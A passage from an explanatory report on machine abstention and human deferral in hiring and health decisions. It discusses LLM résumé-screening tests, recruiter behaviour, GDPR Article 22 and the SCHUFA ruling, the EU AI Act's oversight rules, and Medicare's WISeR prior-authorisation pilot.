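where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the items' features, γ is the distance below which the system abstains, and c is the price. They chose this rule for theoretical reasons. A model whose scores change only gradually can't reliably separate two nearly identical items, so training comes with no useful guarantee unless the system can set such pairs aside.

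In hiring, the similarity between two applicants is a poor guide to how uncertain their ranking is. Two nurses' applications may be identical except that only one nurse has a valid licence, which makes the comparison easy. A career changer and a recent graduate may have little in common and be very hard to compare.

Mao and colleagues report the average loss on a set of small photographs at three penalties for abstaining, which is enough to calculate how often the system abstained. At the largest distance they tried, it abstained on about 59% of pairs, but the error rate on the rest fell only from 8.3% to about 6.4%. If closeness had identified errors well, abstaining on that many pairs should have removed far more of them.

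Ferrara and colleagues prefer a fixed budget of abstentions to a penalty for each abstention, because the penalty is as hard to set for an employer as for a hospital. A single penalty also ignores that the order of two applicants matters little when both are far down the list. But if the budget is a share of all pairs of applicants, the number of pairs that human experts may have to review grows with the square of the number of applicants.

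| Applicants | Pairs | Comparisons handed over at 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | about 50 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | about 125,000 |

At two minutes each, 5,000 comparisons would take a recruiter about 167 hours, while reading all 1,000 applications at the same pace would take 33 hours. An employer would therefore need to set a fixed number of comparisons to send to recruiters, rather than a fixed percentage.

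It would also need to choose comparisons that could change the shortlist. Without ties, the least certain pairs are those with the closest scores, and most of these are in the middle of the list, where applicants are most crowded. If the scores of 1,000 applicants follow a bell curve and the system hands over the closest 1% of pairs, or about 5,000 comparisons, on average fewer than one will be between someone on a ten-person shortlist and someone off it. The employer could instead hand over only uncertain comparisons between someone on the shortlist and someone off it, much as Texas has people re-mark essays close to a performance level.

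### Language models comparing applications

Employers can also ask a general-purpose language model which of two applicants is better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on pairs of invented résumés for real job advertisements. In some pairs, one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more, so the right response was to choose that applicant. In others, the two were equally qualified, so the right response was to abstain. The table gives results for software engineering jobs.

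| Model | Chose the better applicant | Wrongly abstained | Abstained on equal applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |

Gemma rarely abstained, even when it had no reason to prefer either applicant. Llama abstained on most pairs of equally qualified applicants, but also on a quarter of the pairs with a clear answer. With real résumés from an online forum, Llama wrongly abstained on 57% of the pairs with a clear answer. Newer models may do better, but the test would still be easier than hiring, where one applicant often has more experience and the other a better degree, and a list of qualifications isn't enough to decide between them.

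Castleman and colleagues expect many applicants for competitive jobs to differ only slightly. When the better applicant had one extra qualification, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. For most models, most errors were needless abstentions. The researchers prefer these to wrong choices because a recruiter can still correct them, although each one adds to the recruiter's work.

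Abstention has a different meaning here than in BALToR, which can return "tied" as a confident answer. If the system doesn't know which applicant is better, the recruiter may be able to find out by reading more closely. If it knows that the two are equal, more reading won't help, and handing her the pair may lead her to choose on grounds unrelated to the job, so drawing lots might be fairer.

### What is known about tools in use

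Public evidence doesn't settle whether commercial hiring tools abstain when they are unsure. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, explains that outsiders can't fully reconstruct any working system because the data and experiments are confidential. Companies' annual reports describe strategy and scale but not errors on individual candidates. Product announcements give usage figures that the company selects and no one independently checks. The UK's data protection regulator audited recruitment AI providers and issued almost 300 recommendations, on problems such as tools that inferred applicants' ethnicity, but it didn't compare how well the tools made predictions.

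Zhao and Wei cite an unusually detailed record from the UK Department for Education. It describes a system with routing thresholds, human checks on a risk-based sample, and a fallback to human review. However, the system checks the quality of apprenticeship advertisements, not applicants, and the department published the record before putting the system into use.

Zhao and Wei recommend selective prediction for recruitment, but the methods they cite come from general tests on documents and still need testing in hiring. They also suggest that the system shouldn't send every uncertain case to a recruiter. If an application doesn't mention a certificate, the system could ask the applicant for proof, which would often be cheaper and fairer than asking a recruiter to guess. More effort should go into following up a missing licence than a missing phone number.

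The best-documented tool in use is at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where it recommends 100 people for recruiters to consider contacting about each vacancy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies there over 27 months. Recruiters checked the list for 63% of vacancies and went straight to their own searches for the rest. This is the reverse of deferral, because the recruiter decides when to use the tool, often based on how hard the job seems or which industry it is in.

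### Do recruiters correct the machine?

At Jobindex, recruiters changed what the system proposed. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The system's top choices, on vacancies where recruiters checked the list | 0.71 |
| People recruiters contacted from that list | 0.79 |
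| People they then found by searching | 0.88 |
| People contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

The first three rows cover the same vacancies, so they are good evidence that recruiters moved the results closer to equal rates. The comparison with the last row is weaker because recruiters chose which lists to skip and the ratio counts everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a different mix of jobs could explain the gap. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired, so nobody can say whether the recruiters' choices were better in other ways.

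Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applications with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates were equally qualified men from four racial groups, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Without AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HR Dive reports that their choices matched the AI's bias when it was moderate and were only slightly less biased than the recommendations when it was severe. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that up to 90% of participants chose the favoured candidates.

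A European Commission study gave fair or biased AI recommendations to human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that 1,411 professionals took part. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were as likely to follow biased advice as fair advice. Its earlier account, *Fair decision-making* (2024), says they "largely ignored AI advice". Both can be true if they followed little advice of either kind.

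This result may differ from Wilson's because people have little to go on except the recommendation when candidates are equally qualified. A ranking system would often hand over comparisons like this, so it would be sensible to hide the system's preference from the recruiter on those pairs and to vary which applicant appears first.

Abstaining when unsure would not have protected Wilson's participants from a system that was both biased and confident, however.

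People may also be wrong when they disagree with a machine. Zhao and Wei cite a study of 15 service firms in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations hired worse workers on average. The managers chose when to make those exceptions, so the result may not apply to comparisons that a system hands over because it is unsure. Experience may not prevent mistakes. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

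### The applicant nobody sees

Suppose 4,000 people apply for one job and the employer will interview 20. The ranking system places one strong applicant 2,500th because it misreads her unusual job titles. It assigns high confidence to ranking each of the top 20 above her, so it never refers those comparisons to a recruiter.

The system may be unsure whether she is better than the applicant in 2,501st place. If it hands over that pair, a recruiter will read her application, but only to make a comparison that can move her by about one place. If the employer concentrates human review near the shortlist line, as it should, nobody will read her application at all. Lowering coverage a little doesn't help, because the system is sure about the comparison it got wrong.

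An applicant whom a ranker wrongly ranks too low might also have been overlooked without one. *Better Together* (2025), which reports two experiments with AI interviews, describes crude filtering as unavoidable when a recruiter receives thousands of applications. At Jobindex, recruiters look at about 106 people per vacancy in a database of more than 180,000. But recruiters take different shortcuts, so one may notice an applicant whom another overlooks. If many employers use the same ranker, the same error could exclude her from all of them.

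The employer's records will not reveal the mistake. As Zhao and Wei explain, an outcome exists only for people who got through every earlier stage:

P(hired) = P(seen) × P(interviewed | seen) × P(hired | interviewed)

For our applicant, the first factor is close to zero, so we can't learn anything about her from the last two. Her outcome is missing, but a careless developer might record it as a rejection. A ranker trained on such records would learn that people with her job titles never get hired, and would rank the next applicant with those titles low with even more confidence.

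A second way onto the shortlist would give her a chance. Jobindex recruiters can provide one by searching the database themselves after seeing the recommendations. An employer could also have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the ranks. If 1% of the 3,980 people off the shortlist deserved an interview, a sample of 100 would contain one of them on average, so the employer would have to combine samples from many vacancies to estimate how often the ranker makes this mistake. The sample would help few applicants, but interviewing the strongest people in it would start to supply the outcomes missing from the records.

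## What the law requires of the person who takes over

European data-protection law gives the most protection to people whose cases a machine decides alone. Under abstention, however, human experts review the uncertain cases, and the machine decides the rest. In the hypothetical hospital that hands over 200 of its 1,000 cases, the legal rights would belong mainly to the other 800 patients.

This mismatch is partly useful because the 800 include the 40 confident errors that deferral can't catch. But a right to ask for a human helps only the people who ask, as with appeals in Texas. The 200 patients lose the special protection once a person decides their cases, so it matters a lot whether that person really makes the decision.

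### Decisions by machine alone

The rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similarly significant degree. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

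Article 22 is worded as a right, but the court reads it as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if no applicant complains. An organisation may leave a decision to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

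The rules are stricter for health data, which a machine may use to decide alone only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A Dutch screening programme that let software clear women without a radiologist would probably need either such consent or such a law.

None of these conditions depends on the system's confidence, so the law treats a refusal made at 99% confidence the same as one made at 55%, provided no human was involved in either.

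### Scores that people follow

The 2023 case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes this score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her data. It told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions.

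The German court handling the dispute found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

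Putting a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't take a case outside Article 22 if she nearly always follows the score. This favours deferral in which the person never sees the system's answer, because a loan officer can't draw strongly on a score she hasn't seen. Withheld advice carries more risk of falling under Article 22. A clinician or recruiter might think independently about the cases where the system gives no advice but follow its advice almost automatically in the rest, and under SCHUFA those advised cases could fall within the article. The court didn't set a percentage above which following a score counts as drawing strongly on it.

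SCHUFA involved one organisation that scored people and another that made the decisions, so it doesn't directly cover an employer that uses its own ranking tool, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If recruiters read only the top 100 applications, the ranking alone determines the outcome for the applicant in 2,500th place, because no human considers her application.

The CJEU ruled on credit scores again in February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency used their data to reach the result, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. When a system routes cases automatically, a full explanation would arguably include why it did not refer the case to a person.

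### What counts as human involvement

Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely approving whatever the machine produces is token involvement and doesn't meet the requirement.

Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, while the original remains in force in the EU. The new British test is whether the decision had "meaningful human involvement". British law now allows most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, as long as people can find out about them, respond, get human intervention and contest the result. The changes are in force, according to the regulator's page, the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The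 EU may loosen its rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, in a package separate from its changes to the AI Act.

Under either version, the test applies to each decision separately. If a hospital has doctors read its 200 uncertain images, the other 800 decisions are still solely automated, however good the doctors are. Random checks change little, because an expert who reads 20 of the 800 is involved in only those 20.

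### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

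High-risk systems include those that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide on admissions or mark students' work. But Article 14 doesn't bind them yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by the end of July (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for education and employment systems. For AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation, it is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed the rules because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

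An abstaining system arguably satisfies Article 14 on the cases it doesn't hand over. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they review every output, and it lets the oversight measures vary with the system's risk and autonomy. If a person had to review every output, automatic routing would be impossible for any high-risk use, and the Act doesn't ban it.

The opposing argument starts from the power to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". People can't use that power on outputs they never see. Under automatic routing, the system also uses its own confidence to choose which cases people review, so they don't see the cases where it is confidently wrong.

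The second argument seems stronger against systems that rely on abstention alone. An exam board would have a much better case if it also re-marked scripts at random, let staff reopen any mark, and had someone who watched for drift and could switch the engine off. No court has ruled on this, and none is likely to for some time, given the new dates.

The clause on automation bias concerns awareness, so it may also achieve less than it seems to. The clinicians in Jabbour's study missed more treatments even after confirming that they understood the abstention message.

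### Machines that may only say yes

Under a one-way rule in American health insurance, a machine may approve a request for prior authorisation, but only a person may refuse it. Insurers often require doctors to get this approval before a treatment as a condition of paying for it.

Since January 2025, California law has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that judgement. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal on those grounds individually, using independent medical judgement. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a growing body of similar state legislation.

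A one-way rule largely removes the mismatch in European law. Suppose a machine would confidently refuse 150 of 1,000 requests, and 12 of those refusals would be wrong. An ordinary confidence threshold leaves all 12 patients without treatment. The one-way rule sends all 150 requests to a clinician, who can correct as many of the 12 errors as she notices. This gives the insurer 150 extra reviews, and still nobody reads the confident approvals, but a wrong approval usually harms the insurer more than the patient.

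The answers a machine may give without human review should depend on which mistake does more harm. In cancer screening, patients welcome a "normal" result, but a wrong one does more harm than an unnecessary recall. A one-way rule would therefore let software recall a woman but require a person to clear her. Schemes that leave low-risk mammograms and normal chest X-rays unread by a person do the reverse.

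### Medicare's pilot

The largest public test of a one-way rule is WISeR, a six-year Medicare pilot that began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation, but WISeR introduced it for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain. In each state, one technology company handles the requests.

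The rules are in the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. Before refusing a request, the company must have a clinician review it and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. The company should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The doctor can also skip prior authorisation, treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

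Humata Health is the company responsible for Oklahoma. Its head, Jeremy Friese, says in BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that its AI "can only be used to say yes". If the AI isn't sure that it has found all the required information, a nurse or doctor reviews the request. This is deferral in the strict sense, because the reviewer gets a request the AI hasn't decided. But the guide requires only that a clinician "confirm" that a request fails the criteria, so a company could also give her a proposed refusal to sign, which would leave the review open to automation bias.

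Some unfavourable outcomes fall outside the clinician's review. A company can dismiss a request for reasons such as an invalid Medicare number, and according to the guide, dismissed requests get no review for medical necessity. Neither a dismissal nor an unanswered request is a refusal, but both leave the patient without approval. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found a status report that mentioned a request still unanswered after 83 days. California's wording is better here because it covers delay as well as denial.

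The companies earn nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, their fee starts at 25% of what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area. If that is $2,000, the fee is $500, before a discount for refusals that would have happened anyway. A poor quality score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF, so by at most $50 in this example. CMS argues that the clinician's review and unlimited resubmissions discourage wrongful refusals. The company also loses its fee if the doctor wins a resubmission within 120 days or a later appeal, but it keeps the fee for a wrongful refusal if the doctor or patient gives up.

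*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies within the first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. The company there took responsibility for the backlog and reported that it had fixed most of the causes. In Washington, CMS questioned the company Virtix about its "denial patterns", and EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

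It is harder to tell whether clinicians really review the refusals. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle whose injection Medicare refused three times, told BBC Science Focus that he learned after the third refusal that AI had made the decision. Under the rules, a clinician should have confirmed it. Yasamin Alazawi, who submits requests for a surgical clinic in the same state, said the reasons given for refusals usually didn't match the doctor's findings, as if nobody had read the documents. Every refusal the clinic appealed was reversed. Virtix attributes some refusals to missing documents. One clinic's appeals are a small, selected sample, but they fit what one would expect if reviewers signed refusals without reading the file.

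The pilot's future is uncertain. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating the pilot before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The stopgap law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill that would cut off the pilot's funding.

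### Who answers for a handed-over case

Suppose a system abstains on an X-ray at three in the morning and passes it to a junior doctor who is covering several wards. She looks at it for 20 seconds and misses a fracture. The hospital's log shows that the system abstained and that she signed the report.

The doctor is responsible if she read the image carelessly. But the hospital chose the threshold, the staffing and the number of other images waiting. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. Deferral can put the doctor in this position because selective risk leaves out the cases the system hands over, so an error on one of those hard images can count only as hers.

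Under the GDPR, whoever determines how and why personal data are used must comply with the rules and be able to prove it, even when a doctor or recruiter takes over a case. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. National negligence rules, rather than either of these laws, determine who pays when a patient sues. When the system decides a case itself, no doctor has taken over, so any blame must fall on the hospital, the developer or both.

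The person who takes over has to be free to decide either way, or the handover is only formal. A reviewer whose employer earns $500 from a refusal and nothing from an approval has authority on paper but an incentive to refuse. Paying her employer the same for both would be safer. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) call for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that EFF also questions whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the AI. CMS had already stated in its description of the pilot that appropriately licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay.

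The person also needs the whole file and, ideally, the reason the system abstained, so that she knows whether to retake a blurred image or consult a specialist about an unfamiliar disease. She doesn't need the system's uncertain answer, since seeing such answers made people less accurate in the wildlife experiment.

Time is the easiest of these to measure and to neglect. Medicare's guide sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum time for reading a request. A clinician who must clear 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, and that figure alone may show whether she could have read them.

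A low rate of disagreement with the machine is harder to interpret, because the machine may be right. An auditor could test whether clinicians judge cases themselves by slipping in files that clearly meet the criteria, marked as the machine marks doubtful cases or proposed refusals, and counting how many they approve.
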